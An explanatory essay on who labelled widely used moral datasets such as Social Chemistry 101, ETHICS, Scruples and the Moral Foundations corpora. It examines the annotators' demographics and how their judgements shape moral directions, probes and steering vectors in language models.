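# Who Labelled the Moral Datasets, and How Their Judgements Shape Moral Directions in Language Models

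## From a person's judgement to a direction inside a model

Language models are computer programs that predict text piece by piece. They acquire most of their abilities in pretraining, when they learn to continue large amounts of text from books and the web. That text is full of praise and blame, but nothing marks which judgements are correct, so researchers who want to teach or test a model on right and wrong need labelled examples. They collect these in moral datasets, which pair short texts about conduct with judgements such as "wrong", "acceptable" or "rude". The people who write or label the texts are called annotators, though for some recent datasets another language model does this work.

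Researchers also use moral datasets to study a model's internal workings. A model produces long lists of numbers as it processes text, and these numbers often differ between texts that annotators labelled right and texts they labelled wrong. A direction is the line along which the two groups separate. Developers can use it as a warning signal, or shift the model's numbers along it to change its answers. Both uses depend on labels that particular people supplied.

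*SOCIAL CHEMISTRY 101* (Forbes, Hwang and colleagues, 2020) uses the example "It's rude to run the blender at 5am" to define a rule of thumb, the basic unit of its dataset of everyday norms.

### A worker writes the rule

Forbes and colleagues showed each worker a one-sentence situation and asked for one to five rules of thumb that it brought to mind. They told workers to explain the basics of acceptable conduct as if to a five-year-old. Every rule needed an action (running the blender at 5am) and a judgement of it (it's rude). "Boats are expensive" would not count because it contains no judgement of an action.

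Nobody told the workers what to think about blenders, so their work fits what *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (2021) calls descriptive annotation, in which annotators report their own beliefs. In prescriptive annotation, they apply one belief spelled out in the guidelines.

Researchers usually find annotators through a crowdworking platform, a website where people do small paid tasks. For two decades the best known was Amazon Mechanical Turk, which opened in late 2005. It closed permanently on 30 September 2026, according to Amazon Mechanical Turk's *Mechanical Turk is no longer available*. Kauffman (2026), in *Mechanical Turk is Closing. The Workers Who Built AI Are Still Here*, describes depending on the site for full-time work. Employers, or "requesters", posted tasks ranging from surveys to content moderation, typically for low pay. Much of the material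 in moral datasets came from the site. *Assessing Moral Judgment by Large Language Models* (Clausen, Kutuzov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 45 such datasets, reports that Mechanical Turk workers alone wrote four of the five parts of ETHICS, one of the most widely used.

Requesters tend to choose workers by their record of good work and pay little attention to their background. Denton, Díaz and colleagues (2021), in *Whose Ground Truth?*, object that platforms often present workers as interchangeable, although people from different communities can read the same subjective task differently. Background hardly matters when workers copy figures off a receipt, but it may matter when they write a rule about the blender. Someone with a thin party wall and someone whose nearest neighbour is a mile away could reasonably write different rules.

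### Other workers rate it

The rule then went to a worker, usually not the one who wrote it, for what Forbes and colleagues call a breakdown. This worker separated the action from the judgement and chose labels from fixed lists. One list ran from "very bad" to "very good", and its "bad" step explicitly covered rude conduct, so the blender rule belongs there. The instructions told workers to record the judgement already in the rule and leave out their own opinion. A worker who saw no harm in an early smoothie could express this only in a separate answer, which estimated how many people would probably agree. That estimate is one worker's guess about other people, though it can look like a poll result in the finished dataset.

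Researchers measure inter-annotator agreement by having several annotators label the same item independently and counting how often the labels match, usually with a correction for chance matches. Suppose five people rate the blender rule, and four choose "bad" while one chooses "OK". Agreement is fairly high, which means these five mostly read the rule alike. Five people of similar background might well do so even if the rest of the world did not. Low agreement need not mean careless work, and Denton and colleagues regard disagreement as a possible signal about the task.

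Workers also said which moral foundations a rule involved. Moral Foundations Theory, which Jonathan Haidt, Jesse Graham and other psychologists developed, holds that moral judgements are quick and intuitive and rest on several innate concerns, which each culture develops in its own way. The usual five are care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity, and some versions add liberty. Forbes and colleagues let workers choose any number of these five, including none. In the blender example, a worker might pick care because the noise could wake a neighbour. Psychologists who favour a harm-based account, among them Chelsea Schein and Kurt Gray, argue that the foundations are not separate, because all moral judgements largely come down to perceived harm between people. Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, found separable directions for the five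 foundations in 14 models and count this as evidence that the foundations are separate. This inference is weaker than the finding itself, because stories about disobedience and stories about cruelty differ in subject matter, and a model could tell them apart whether or not people condemn both for the same reason.

### A rule keeps it or drops it

Before using a dataset on a model, researchers often apply a consensus filter, which keeps an item only if enough annotators gave it the same label. In *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models*, Liga, Yu and Magnini (2026) had five annotators rate 242 pairs of short phrases, each with a better and a worse version. Among other conditions, a pair stayed only if at least four annotators picked the version that the researchers had intended as better, and at least four identified the intended kind of standard, moral or otherwise.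 The filter kept 227 pairs.

Forbes and colleagues were more permissive. Workers could set aside a rule as confusing, vague or low quality, and did so for about 2% of rules. A clear rule that would split public opinion could stay, with a label marking it as controversial, so later users can decide whether to include it. *Do Emotions Influence Moral Judgment in Large Language Models?* (2026) divided the dataset by estimated agreement and focused on 4,678 situations with contested norms, which a consensus filter would remove. The blender rule could therefore be included in one study and left out of another because of a worker's guess about what other people think.

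When an item has several labels, researchers commonly take a majority vote. Four votes for "bad" and one for "OK" become "bad", and the published label doesn't show that anyone disagreed. The dissenter may have misread the question, or may be a nurse who gets home from a night shift at half past four and wants breakfast, but the majority label is the same either way. Denton and colleagues warn that majority voting can exclude the perspectives of minority annotators.

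### A model turns the text into numbers

A model splits a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer produces a list of numbers for every token, called the hidden state. The model's answer comes from the hidden state of the last token. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a fairly small model with 28 layers, each hidden state has 3,584 numbers.

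That model is one of three studied in *Rule vs. Consequence* (Shi, 2026), which used items like the blender example. Shi drew scenarios from Social Chemistry 101, ETHICS and Moral Stories, a dataset of short narratives about people who keep or break a norm, and attached questions to them. Some questions cited a rule and others asked about consequences. For the blender example, a model would read a description of someone making a smoothie before dawn, followed by the question "Given the social rule that it's rude to run the blender at 5am, is this action acceptable?" Shi took the correct answer, called the gold label, from the original dataset. Shi then recorded the model's hidden state at the final token, where it is about to reply.

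A hidden state of 3,584 numbers is a point in a space with 3,584 axes, just as two numbers give a point on a map. If the texts with the gold label "acceptable" sit mostly in one region of that space and the "unacceptable" ones in another, an arrow from one region to the other is a direction. The simplest way to find it is to average the hidden states of each group and subtract one average from the other. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) computes its moral directions this way, from Moral Stories, ETHICS and a set of fables, but its two groups are morally loaded texts and morally neutral ones. A kind act and a cruel act could fall on the same side of such a direction. A "moral direction" therefore need not distinguish right from wrong, because what it distinguishes depends on the two groups of text used to compute it.

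Shi used a linear probe instead. This is a classifier that multiplies each number in the hidden state by a weight and adds up the results. Training adjusts the weights until the total is high for one label and low for the other. Together, the weights form an arrow in the model's space, which serves as the direction. Researchers can train a separate probe for each label at each layer. *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (2026) does this for six moral foundations at 16 layers, which gives 96 directions in a single model.

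Any one worker's opinion has little effect on the direction. Shi's training set had 360 examples with a permissive answer and 360 with a prohibitive one. If the blender question were among them and Shi had simply averaged each side, the question would have contributed 1/360 of its side's average. Averaging largely cancels individual oddities but keeps whatever the texts on one side have in common, which may include a shared moral outlook, a favourite topic or a habit of phrasing as well as wrongness.

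Once researchers have a direction, they can measure how far along it any new text falls. A moral monitor is a score, obtained either this way or from the text itself, that a developer uses to flag immoral content or intent. Yu and colleagues scored Reddit posts along their foundation directions and checked the scores against labels people had given the same posts. A steering vector is a direction that a developer adds to the hidden states while the model runs, to change what it writes. Shi's probe for permissive and prohibitive answers made no mistakes on the benchmark's test questions, but steering along its direction had mixed effects. On permissible actions, the model moved towards "acceptable" if the question cited a rule, and slightly away from it if the question was about consequences.

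### When a record becomes a verdict

A label can be read as a record of what some people judge or as a claim about what is right. Clausen and colleagues use the standard terms for this distinction. Descriptive ethics is the study of how people sort conduct into right and wrong, without taking a stance on whether they are correct, and normative ethics is the study of what makes an act right or wrong. Forbes and colleagues firmly treat their rules of thumb as descriptive. On that reading, the blender label means that a worker in North America offered this as a norm when prompted.

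The label loses some of that meaning each time someone reuses it. *TrustGPT* (2023), a benchmark for language models, sorts the dataset's judgements into "good", "bad" and "okay", and files "it's rude" under "it's bad". After this merger, nobody can tell from the label alone whether it was applied to a breach of etiquette or to a serious wrong such as burglary. Clausen and colleagues distinguish impolite conduct from immoral conduct and leave etiquette out of their survey, so by their definition the blender rule may not be a moral judgement at all.

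The larger change comes when the label becomes a training target, the answer a model is trained to give. Training usually treats any other answer as an error and adjusts the model to make that error rarer. Testing has a similar effect when researchers report a model's "accuracy" against the labels, because the word implies that the annotators were right. Clausen and colleagues prefer "agreement". A linear probe leaves the model unchanged, but the probe is also trained on targets, and the resulting direction is named after the labels without showing who chose them.

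Researchers have argued about this step in the case of Delphi, a model that gives moral verdicts on everyday situations. Its training data, the Commonsense Norm Bank, combines Social Chemistry 101, ETHICS, Moral Stories and other material. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models* (2026) describes it as a would-be "textbook" of everyday ethics for AI. In *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (2021), Delphi's makers distinguish "people think abandoning babies is bad" from "abandoning babies is bad" and say that their work rests on claims of the first kind. *A Word on Machine Ethics* (2021) replies that giving an ethical judgement is itself a normative act, whatever the makers intended.

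The critics are right about the outputs. A person who asks about the blender and is told "it's rude" gets a verdict and learns nothing about the sample of workers behind it. Delphi's makers could keep their distinction only by identifying those people in the answer. The same test applies to directions. A researcher who reports that a direction predicts certain annotators' labels is describing those annotators and the model, while a developer who blocks every text on the "wrong" side is enforcing the annotators' judgement.

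The choice of annotators is therefore important. In 2010 the psychologists Joseph Henrich, Steven Heine and Ara Norenzayan complained that their discipline drew conclusions about humanity from people in Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic (WEIRD) societies, who are often unusual by world standards. The same complaint can be made about moral datasets. Forbes and colleagues restricted their study to the norms of English-speaking cultures in North America. Clausen and colleagues trace most of the datasets in their survey to the resulting dataset and two others, and all three depend mainly on Reddit and crowdwork. One objection to the WEIRD critique is that it divides societies into two groups and treats the people in each as alike. Nearly all of Forbes and colleagues' workers had lived in the United States for ten years or more, yet the women and city-dwellers among them tended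 to expect wider agreement with a judgement than the others did.

Clausen and colleagues concede that even a perfectly representative sample of annotators would not make the answers morally correct. Yu and colleagues point out that training on mostly English text can itself tilt a model towards WEIRD values, in which case the tilt is there before researchers use a moral dataset. A direction that separates "right" from "wrong" may therefore reflect the judgements of the workers who labelled the examples, the researchers who decided which labels to keep, or the millions of people who wrote the text on which the model was first trained.

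## Who labelled the everyday-ethics datasets

The rules in Social Chemistry 101 came from a pool of 137 workers, and Forbes and colleagues published figures on the workers' age, sex, race, schooling and home life. ETHICS and Scruples, the other two datasets from which most later ones descend, report no such figures. Many of their labels come from Reddit users, whom the researchers did not recruit and knew little about.

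### The 137 workers of Social Chemistry 101

Forbes and colleagues vetted their workers in stages. Candidates first took a paid qualification, which included a quiz on each guideline, and wrote sample rules for the researchers to read. Those who passed moved to a staging pool, where they wrote rules for a few situations and the researchers reviewed every rule. They then joined the main group, whose work the researchers spot-checked batch by batch.

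This procedure selects people who follow instructions well rather than people from a range of backgrounds, and it keeps the group small. If the 137 workers had shared the work equally, each would have written more than 2,100 of the 292,000 rules. Crowdworkers rarely share work equally, so the most active may have written many more.

Women made up 55% of the group and men 45%. Of the workers, 89% identified as white and 7% as Black, or about 122 white workers, ten Black workers and five or six people from all other backgrounds combined. Most were fairly young, with 27% in their twenties, 39% in their thirties and 19% in their forties. A bachelor's degree was the highest qualification for 44%, and another 36% had some college experience or an associate degree. Nearly half (47%) considered themselves middle class and 41% working class. About half lived in suburbs, and the rest were split evenly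 between urban and rural areas.

Just over half of the annotators were single, and 63% had no children. This matters more than it might in another dataset because many of the situations they wrote rules for concern family life, such as "I'm scared of being a dad".

In the 2020 US census, taken the year the dataset appeared, about 62% of residents gave white as their only race, or 71% counting those who also gave another race. About 12% gave Black as their only race. By this rough comparison, white people were heavily over-represented among the workers, and the Black share was a little over half the national one. Hispanic people made up 19% of the population, but Forbes and colleagues give no figure for Hispanic workers.

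On other measures the workers were closer to the US population as a whole, which was 51% women. About 38% of Americans aged 25 and over had at least a bachelor's degree, so the workers were somewhat better educated than average. They were also younger, with 85% between 21 and 49, compared with about half of American adults.

Almost all the workers (94%) had spent ten or more years in the United States. The figure would be similar for a random sample of American adults, because only about one resident in seven was an immigrant and most immigrants had arrived more than a decade earlier. The dataset is meant to cover North America, but the workers' histories suggest that its norms are overwhelmingly those of the United States.

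Forbes and colleagues give no figures on workers' religion, so nobody can check whether religious and secular workers wrote different rules about, say, divorce or drinking. They also had no direct measure of workers' politics. Instead, they asked workers which state they lived in and scored each state from Republican to Democratic by its votes in the last four national elections, so a conservative in California would count as a Democrat. The score describes a worker's surroundings, which may influence what the worker thinks other people believe, but it is a poor guide to the worker's own opinions.

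Most rules were also labelled by only one worker. The dataset has 292,000 rules and about 365,000 breakdowns, the sets of labels that workers attached to the rules. Each rule has at least one breakdown, so at most about 73,000 rules can have more than one. That leaves at least about 219,000 rules, or three-quarters of the total, that only one worker labelled. A typical entry therefore depends on two people, one who wrote the rule and one who labelled it. The main exception is a set of 400 rules, each labelled by 50 workers, which Forbes and colleagues used to study how the labels varied with workers' backgrounds.

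### ETHICS and Scruples: workers without a profile

In *Aligning AI With Shared Human Values* (2020), Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues introduced ETHICS, a set of more than 130,000 examples about justice, duty, virtue, well-being and commonsense morality. They collected the examples in spring 2020, mostly through Mechanical Turk, from English speakers in the United States, Canada and Great Britain. Workers had to pass a qualification test before they could write scenarios, and other workers then relabelled the scenarios.

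Hendrycks and colleagues do not give the number of workers or describe their backgrounds. They filled in a datasheet, a standard questionnaire about how a dataset was collected and from whom. They answered "No" to the question of whether the dataset identifies any subpopulations, for example by age or gender. They also acknowledge that most examples came from Western countries and that the choice of sample may have introduced some bias.

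Hendrycks and colleagues asked for clear-cut cases, avoided divisive topics such as capital punishment, and discarded items on which workers disagreed. These choices should make the labellers' backgrounds matter less, because if nearly everyone agrees that a scenario is wrong, it should make little difference who labels it. But the workers who decided which cases were clear-cut came from the same three countries, and people elsewhere may dispute what those workers agreed on. To check this, Hendrycks and colleagues had workers in India relabel some of the scenarios, and found high but incomplete agreement.

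One part of the dataset narrowed the viewpoint further. Workers ranking how pleasant two experiences were had to answer from the perspective of a typical person from the US, so a worker in Britain had to guess how an American would rank them.

*SCRUPLES* (Lourie, Le Bras and Choi, 2021) uses labels from both crowdworkers and Reddit users. The crowdworkers labelled a part called Dilemmas, which has 10,000 pairs of actions taken from Reddit posts. Five Mechanical Turk workers chose the less ethical action in each pair, and the researchers collected five extra judgements for each pair they had set aside for testing. In one pair, the actions were telling a mother and grandmother to try to keep their toddler quiet in the library and putting parsley on a roommate's scrambled eggs. All five workers thought the library request was worse.

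Lourie and colleagues vetted these workers with a program called MACE, which estimates how reliable people are from how well their answers agree with one another's. This works well for catching people who click at random, but on moral questions it can also penalise careful workers with unusual views, because they too disagree with the others. The vetting may therefore have made the group's views more uniform before the labelling began.

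The researchers do not report how many workers labelled the dataset, where they lived or anything about their backgrounds. For a separate analysis, they recruited another 1,000 people to answer the same 20 questions. This was a good opportunity to compare groups, but the researchers looked only for patterns in the answers.

### Reddit users as annotators

The rest of the labels in Scruples, and a good part of those in ETHICS, come from a Reddit forum called "Am I the Asshole?" (AITA). People describe a quarrel or an awkward decision and ask whether they were in the wrong. Other users reply with a verdict, usually a code such as YTA (the poster is at fault) or NTA (someone else is). Other codes mean that everyone is at fault, that no one is, or that there isn't enough information to judge. Researchers who use these verdicts as labels are treating the users as annotators, although no one employed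 the users and the researchers gave them no guidelines.

Lourie and colleagues gathered 32,766 posts from November 2018 to April 2019. A program extracted 626,714 verdicts from the comments that replied directly to these posts. Some posts have thousands of verdicts, but the median post has eight, so the "community judgement" on a typical quarrel is the opinion of eight people who saw the post and chose to reply.

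For ETHICS, Hendrycks and colleagues took about 11,000 longer scenarios from the same forum and added up the upvotes for each side on comments that gave a clear verdict. Its annotators are therefore mainly people who upvoted someone else's comment, whereas those in Scruples wrote comments themselves. Reddit users can upvote as many comments as they like, so a hundred votes may come from far fewer than a hundred people. They can also read other people's comments before voting, which makes their verdicts less independent than those of workers who answer separately.

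Social Chemistry 101, by Forbes and colleagues, uses post titles from AITA but not the forum's verdicts. About 30,000 of its 104,000 situations are AITA titles that Lourie and colleagues had collected, and another 32,000 come from a Reddit forum for confessions. The rest are headlines from the advice column Dear Abby and sentences from a collection of simple stories. Reddit users therefore did not judge the situations, but they supplied about six in ten of them, including many about girlfriends and roommates and some about sharing Spotify accounts.

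Little is known about who these users are. Clausen and colleagues describe Reddit as a biased sample made up primarily of young men in North America. They cite a 2021 paper by the linguist Emily Bender and colleagues, which refers to a 2016 Pew Research Center survey that found that 67% of Reddit's American users were men and 64% were between 18 and 29. That survey predates the AITA posts in Scruples by two years and covers the whole site. A forum about weddings, in-laws and shared flats could easily attract different people from one about video games. We therefore can't assume that young men cast most of the AITA votes, or that the voters were a cross-section of the public.

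Reddit has one advantage over paid work, because anonymity may make people less likely to give the answer that makes them look good, as Clausen and colleagues note. But anonymity also leaves no way to check who the users are. On consent, Hendrycks and colleagues state in their datasheet that Mechanical Turk workers knew their data was being collected, but that nobody notified the Reddit users.

The table compares the four groups of annotators.

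| | Social Chemistry 101 workers | ETHICS workers | Scruples workers | AITA users in ETHICS and Scruples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Number** | 137 | Not reported | Total not reported; at least five per pair | Unknown; 626,714 verdicts in Scruples |
| **Recruitment** | Crowdwork | Mechanical Turk | Mechanical Turk | None; users chose to take part |
| **Vetting** | Quiz, review of samples, trial period, spot checks | Qualification test for writers | Reliability score based on agreement | None of the users themselves |
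| **Location** | 94% had ten or more years in the US | US, Canada and Great Britain | Not reported | Not recorded |
| **Sex** | 55% women, 45% men | Not reported | Not reported | Not recorded |
| **Age** | 27% aged 21–29, 39% aged 30–39, 19% aged 40–49 | Not reported | Not reported | Not recorded |
| **Race** | 89% white, 7% Black | Not reported | Not reported | Not recorded |
| **Education** | 44% bachelor's degree, 36% some college or associate degree | Not reported | Not reported | Not recorded |
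| **Politics** | Inferred from home state | Not reported | Not reported | Not recorded |
| **Religion** | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported | Not recorded |

### Moral Stories, Social Bias Frames and NormBank

Some datasets add new texts without adding many new moral opinions. Denis Emelin and colleagues created Moral Stories in 2021 by asking crowdworkers to write stories based on norms from Social Chemistry 101. Clausen and colleagues class both the scenarios and the labels as the work of laypeople, people without special training in ethics. These workers chose the characters and the plot, but the norm they were given already contained a moral judgement. If a Social Chemistry worker had an odd view about lending money to relatives, a Moral Stories worker might write a convincing story based on it.

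Social Bias Frames, which Maarten Sap and colleagues published in 2020, covers a narrower subject. Workers read social media posts and recorded whether each was offensive and which group it demeaned. Three workers from the United States or Canada labelled each post. The workers' average age was 36. As in Social Chemistry 101, 55% were women and a large majority, 82%, were white. Only 4% were Black, 4% Hispanic and 4% Asian, so few of the people judging whether a post demeaned a racial minority belonged to one themselves.

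NormBank, by Caleb Ziems and colleagues, followed in 2023 with about 155,000 norms tied to particular settings and roles. For example, conduct expected of a waiter in a restaurant may be unexpected of a customer. This added detail describes the people in the scene, not the person who labelled it, who may have learned restaurant manners in a country where customers tip 20%. Despite the similar name, NormBank is separate from Commonsense Norm Bank, the collection used to train Delphi.

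### How Commonsense Norm Bank counts the same people again

To train Delphi, their model of moral judgement, Jiang, Hwang and colleagues combined 1.7 million judgements from existing datasets rather than recruiting new annotators, and rewrote the items as questions and answers. *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (2025), the journal version of their work, lists four sources: Social Chemistry 101 (1.5 million judgements), Moral Stories (144,000), Social Bias Frames (28,000) and the commonsense part of ETHICS (21,000). The original 2021 version also used a fifth source, Scruples, to train Delphi to compare two actions.

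Almost nine-tenths of the Delphi collection therefore comes from the work of 137 people on Social Chemistry 101. That is an average of about 11,000 entries per person, but many entries repeat the same judgement in a different form. Jiang and colleagues used templates to turn each item into several entries, about five on average for every rule in Social Chemistry. For example, "It's rude to run the blender at 5am" might appear once as an action with the answer "it's rude" and again as a yes-or-no question.

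The 12,000 stories in Moral Stories became 144,000 judgements, or 12 per story. A rule that one worker wrote in a few seconds could therefore lie behind five entries from Social Chemistry and another 12 from Moral Stories. Seeing the same judgement in several forms helps a model recognise it when a user words the question differently, but the extra entries don't come from extra people. The collection's 1.7 million judgements therefore represent far fewer opinions than a poll of 1.7 million people would.

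The sources also overlap before anyone combines them. One AITA user asked about uninviting a friend from a wedding. Lourie and colleagues could use the post in Scruples, with other Reddit users' verdicts. Forbes and colleagues took its title, and a worker responded with the rule that withdrawing an invitation is tacky. If a Moral Stories worker then used that rule, the same dispute would appear in three datasets that look independent.

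Jiang and colleagues report that Delphi matches the labels on 92.8% of the examples they held back from training, compared with 79.5% for GPT-4, a general-purpose model from OpenAI. The held-back examples come from the same collection as the training examples, so Delphi had already learned these annotators' judgements and phrasing, while GPT-4 had not. The result shows that Delphi predicts these annotators' judgements well, which was its makers' stated aim. It cannot show how well Delphi predicts other people's judgements, and a sample of people from Lagos or Lima might rank the two models differently.

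### The dispute over diversity

Researchers have argued since 2021 about whether Commonsense Norm Bank is diverse. In *Can Machines Learn Morality?*, Delphi's makers connect their method to the American philosopher John Rawls, who proposed in 1951 that studying many of people's moral judgements could reveal the principles behind them. They describe his procedure as gathering the moral opinions of "a wide variety of people" and present Delphi as a way to carry it out on a large scale.

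*A Word on Machine Ethics*, the critique of Delphi published in the same year, objected to calling the data diverse. The description is easy to defend if it refers to subjects, since the collection covers work, money, family, health, pets and much else, and the model trained on it distinguishes between ignoring a call from a friend and ignoring one from parents who abandoned you. The objection is strongest when diversity means a variety of people, because the same 137 people, or a few groups much like them, answered the questions on all these subjects.

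Jiang and colleagues, who made Delphi, have since largely accepted this description of their annotators. They included an appendix on demographics in the earlier paper, but wrote simply of "people's ethical judgments" in its introduction. In the introduction to the journal version, they state that the judgements come "primarily from educated, white crowdworkers in the US". They also changed the abstract to present Delphi as trained to predict the moral judgements of US participants, and they release the collection as a record of "particular participants' moral judgements".

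They still defend the method, partly by arguing that somebody's values have to enter the system and that learning from many ordinary people is better than having a few researchers write the rules. They admit that perfect neutrality may be impossible. This is a reasonable case for consulting the public, but it does not show that they consulted enough of it. The journal version keeps some of the older ambition. It contrasts learning from "people at large" with learning from moral authorities, although the same page names a much narrower group.

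Jiang and colleagues' other argument, if correct, would make the narrowness of the annotator pool less important. They cite research in experimental philosophy which found that people's intuitions about philosophical cases are surprisingly stable across demographic groups. If the same is true of everyday morality, 137 Americans could stand in for a much larger population. But intuitions about a thought experiment may well vary less than opinions about what a daughter owes her parents. Both sides now accept who the annotators were, and their main disagreement is over the empirical question of whether everyday moral judgements are as stable.

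Jiang and colleagues concede that a model trained on crowdsourced morality will pick up prejudices that the workers share, which adding more similar workers would not remove. So they don't rely on stability alone, and propose combining the judgements with principles imposed from above. Rawls similarly revised his own theory so that principles of justice could correct widely held beliefs as well as be corrected by them. Adding principles could filter out some shared prejudices, but the researchers would choose those principles, and the method was supposed to reduce their role. Recruiting different annotators would address the problem more directly.

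### Missing information in newer datasets

The gaps in the early datasets have spread because researchers keep building on those datasets. Clausen and colleagues group 27 of the 45 datasets they surveyed into one family of datasets derived from one another. The family includes HistoiresMorales, a French dataset based on Moral Stories. A French researcher who uses it to test a model may be working with a rule that came, through Moral Stories, from an American crowdworker in Social Chemistry 101, and the label does not mention that worker's background.

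Documentation is often poor even on more basic matters. Clausen and colleagues found that 17 of the 45 datasets stated no theory of morality or gave little more than a theory's name. In three cases they could not tell whether the labels were descriptive or normative. Readers need to know this before they consider the annotators' demographics. Annotators' backgrounds show whose opinions descriptive labels record, but the makers of a dataset with normative labels need to explain why its annotators were qualified to decide.

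*Who Annotates in NLP?* (2026) assesses how natural language processing papers from 2018 to 2025 described their annotators. Its coding scheme covers recruitment, pay, guidelines, expertise and how disagreements were settled. For demographics, it records only whether a paper reports them, as "Yes" or "No". By that standard, Social Chemistry 101 does well and ETHICS does badly. The standard is useful but limited, because a paper reporting that its annotators were 89% white gets the same "Yes" as one reporting a careful national sample.

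Some newer projects collect more information about their annotators. *MM-SCALE* (2026) asks annotators in the United States and Britain to rate the moral acceptability of actions shown with a picture, such as owning up to a theft and returning what was stolen. It collects optional demographic information so that researchers can compare subgroups, and argues that two countries still provide meaningful diversity in age, gender, education, politics and region. This resembles the early defence of Commonsense Norm Bank, but here other researchers could test the claim if enough annotators answer the optional questions.

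It is probably too late to learn more about the people who labelled the older datasets. Hendrycks and colleagues did not keep the raw data from before they cleaned ETHICS, so the scenarios on which workers disagreed are gone. Both they and Lourie and colleagues reached their workers through Mechanical Turk, and its closure removed the most practical way of finding those people again.

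## Trained coders, survey panels and language models as labellers

Small groups of trained coders often label the datasets based on Moral Foundations Theory, and researchers tend to know much more about these coders than about crowdworkers. *Moral Foundations Twitter Corpus* (Hoover, Portillo-Wightman and colleagues, 2020) presents 35,108 tweets labelled by 13 undergraduate research assistants at the University of Southern California. The students answered questionnaires about their politics and moral values, and the researchers collected their grades and SAT scores.

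The students marked which moral concerns a tweet expressed, whether or not they shared those concerns, while the crowdworkers for Social Chemistry 101 wrote rules about conduct. A student who thought a complaint about cheating was unfounded would still label it as being about cheating. Personal opinions should therefore affect the students' labels less, though they can still influence how someone reads an ambiguous tweet.

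### Thirteen students and their politics

Each foundation has a virtue and a vice, such as care and harm, so the students chose from ten categories plus "nonmoral". At least three students labelled each tweet independently. The tweets covered seven topics, including Black Lives Matter, #MeToo and Hurricane Sandy.

The students learned the theory in repeated training sessions and from a written guide. The guide's instructions were to decide whether a tweet had moral content, pick the foundation that fitted best, and then add any others that applied. It also listed anchor words for each category, such as "duty" and "law" for authority. Students kept a log of difficult cases to discuss with the other coders, and early in the project they sometimes changed their labels afterwards. Hoover and colleagues limited this because they thought that pressing coders to agree would hide real ambiguity in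 the tweets.

One example is a message calling everything that is going on with abortion "reprehensible". A secular liberal who wrote this would probably be complaining about women's rights, which belongs under fairness, while a conservative Christian would probably be objecting to abortion itself, which may belong under purity. Coders usually don't know who wrote a tweet, so the guide told them to rely on the text and avoid guessing at the writer's intentions, partly to keep their own cultural assumptions out of the labels. But they couldn't read everything literally, since someone who wants to "MURDER THAT DOG" because it is too cute is expressing affection.

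Ten of the 13 students described themselves as liberal to some degree, two as conservative to some degree and one as moderate. Most of them might think first of women's rights when they read the abortion message. Hoover and colleagues suspected that ideology could substantially affect labels on political tweets, and released the students' profiles so that other researchers could test this.

They measured agreement with Fleiss's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement. Their figures for the whole corpus match those for Hurricane Sandy in every row, probably because of a copying error, so the table covers only the other six topics. It gives the median across those topics, with the lowest and highest values in brackets.

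| Foundation | Students' own average score (0–5) | Agreement on the virtue | Agreement on the vice |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Care / harm** | 3.67 | 0.30 (0.10 to 0.42) | 0.33 (0.18 to 0.39) |
| **Fairness / cheating** | 3.55 | 0.32 (0.03 to 0.53) | 0.32 (0.16 to 0.49) |
| **Loyalty / betrayal** | 1.86 | 0.28 (0.11 to 0.64) | 0.18 (0.06 to 0.36) |
| **Authority / subversion** | 1.96 | 0.19 (−0.10 to 0.54) | 0.18 (0.05 to 0.53) |
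| **Purity / degradation** | 1.46 | 0.22 (0.10 to 0.28) | 0.21 (0.07 to 0.28) |

These figures are low, partly because kappa tends to fall when a category is rare. On a measure adjusted for rarity, agreement on purity is between 0.76 and 0.98, but most of that agreement consists of labellers leaving the purity box blank for the same item.

The students agreed more about care and fairness, the categories that mattered most to them, than about most of the others. Differences in how often the categories appeared do not fully explain this. In the #MeToo tweets, a majority of coders labelled 874 tweets as subversion and only 206 as care, yet agreement was lower for subversion (0.17 against 0.28). People may recognise a moral concern more readily if they share it. Or subversion may just be harder to define, in which case 13 conservatives would have had the same trouble. Two conservative coders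 are too few to show which explanation is right.

Agreement also depended on the topic. For loyalty, it reached 0.64 on Black Lives Matter but only 0.11 on a set of tweets about hate speech. *What Does a Text Classifier Learn about Morality?* (2023) used the corpus to list the words that were most predictive of each moral concern in each topic, according to a trained classifier. Researchers could then compare, for example, which words indicated loyalty in different debates.

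Morteza Dehghani's laboratory, which made the Twitter corpus, also produced the Moral Foundations Reddit Corpus. At least three trained annotators labelled each of its 16,123 comments, which came from 12 forums. They used categories based on a revised version of moral foundations theory, which splits fairness into equality and proportionality (the idea that people should get what they deserve).

Dehghani also co-wrote the study by Yu and colleagues, who tested their foundation directions on the Reddit labels. They describe the full corpus as 61,200 posts, almost four times the number of comments, probably because each annotator's labels are counted separately. If so, a single comment could appear several times in their test, and under two foundations if its annotators disagreed.

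### Vignettes sorted by survey respondents

Yu and colleagues computed the directions from a different source, the Moral Foundations Vignettes, which Scott Clifford and colleagues published in 2015. Each vignette describes in one sentence an act that the reader imagines seeing, such as a teenage boy laughing at an amputee on the subway. Clifford and colleagues wrote each moral vignette to violate only one foundation. They then asked survey respondents in the United States how wrong each act was and why, with the foundations among the possible reasons. A vignette counted as a good example of a foundation if most respondents chose the intended reason. For comparison, the collection also includes breaches of social norms that are odd rather than immoral.

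The respondents had no training in the theory, so their answers are better evidence than the students' labels that ordinary people can use its categories. But they chose from a list of reasons, so someone who thought disobeying a teacher was wrong only because it upset the teacher might still have picked authority because it obviously fitted. Keeping the clearest examples also makes the foundations look more separate than they are in everyday disputes, where one remark can be cruel, unfair and disloyal.

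### Five graduate students and four languages

Trager, Vargas and colleagues (2025) collected detailed information about an even smaller group of annotators for *MFTCXplain*, a dataset of 3,000 tweets in English, Italian, Persian and Portuguese. About half of the tweets are hate speech. The annotators were five graduate students, three women and two men, with an average age of 29. Two students from different parts of Brazil labelled the Portuguese tweets. Each of the other languages had one annotator, so only one person labelled nearly two-thirds of the tweets.

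The five coders learned the theory through lectures, readings, group discussions and practice with feedback. For each tweet with moral content, they chose up to three categories and highlighted the words that justified each choice. Before starting, they completed a survey that covered their politics, religion, household income, sexual orientation and personality, and included a moral foundations questionnaire. Overall, they were more liberal and more educated than average, and had higher household incomes.

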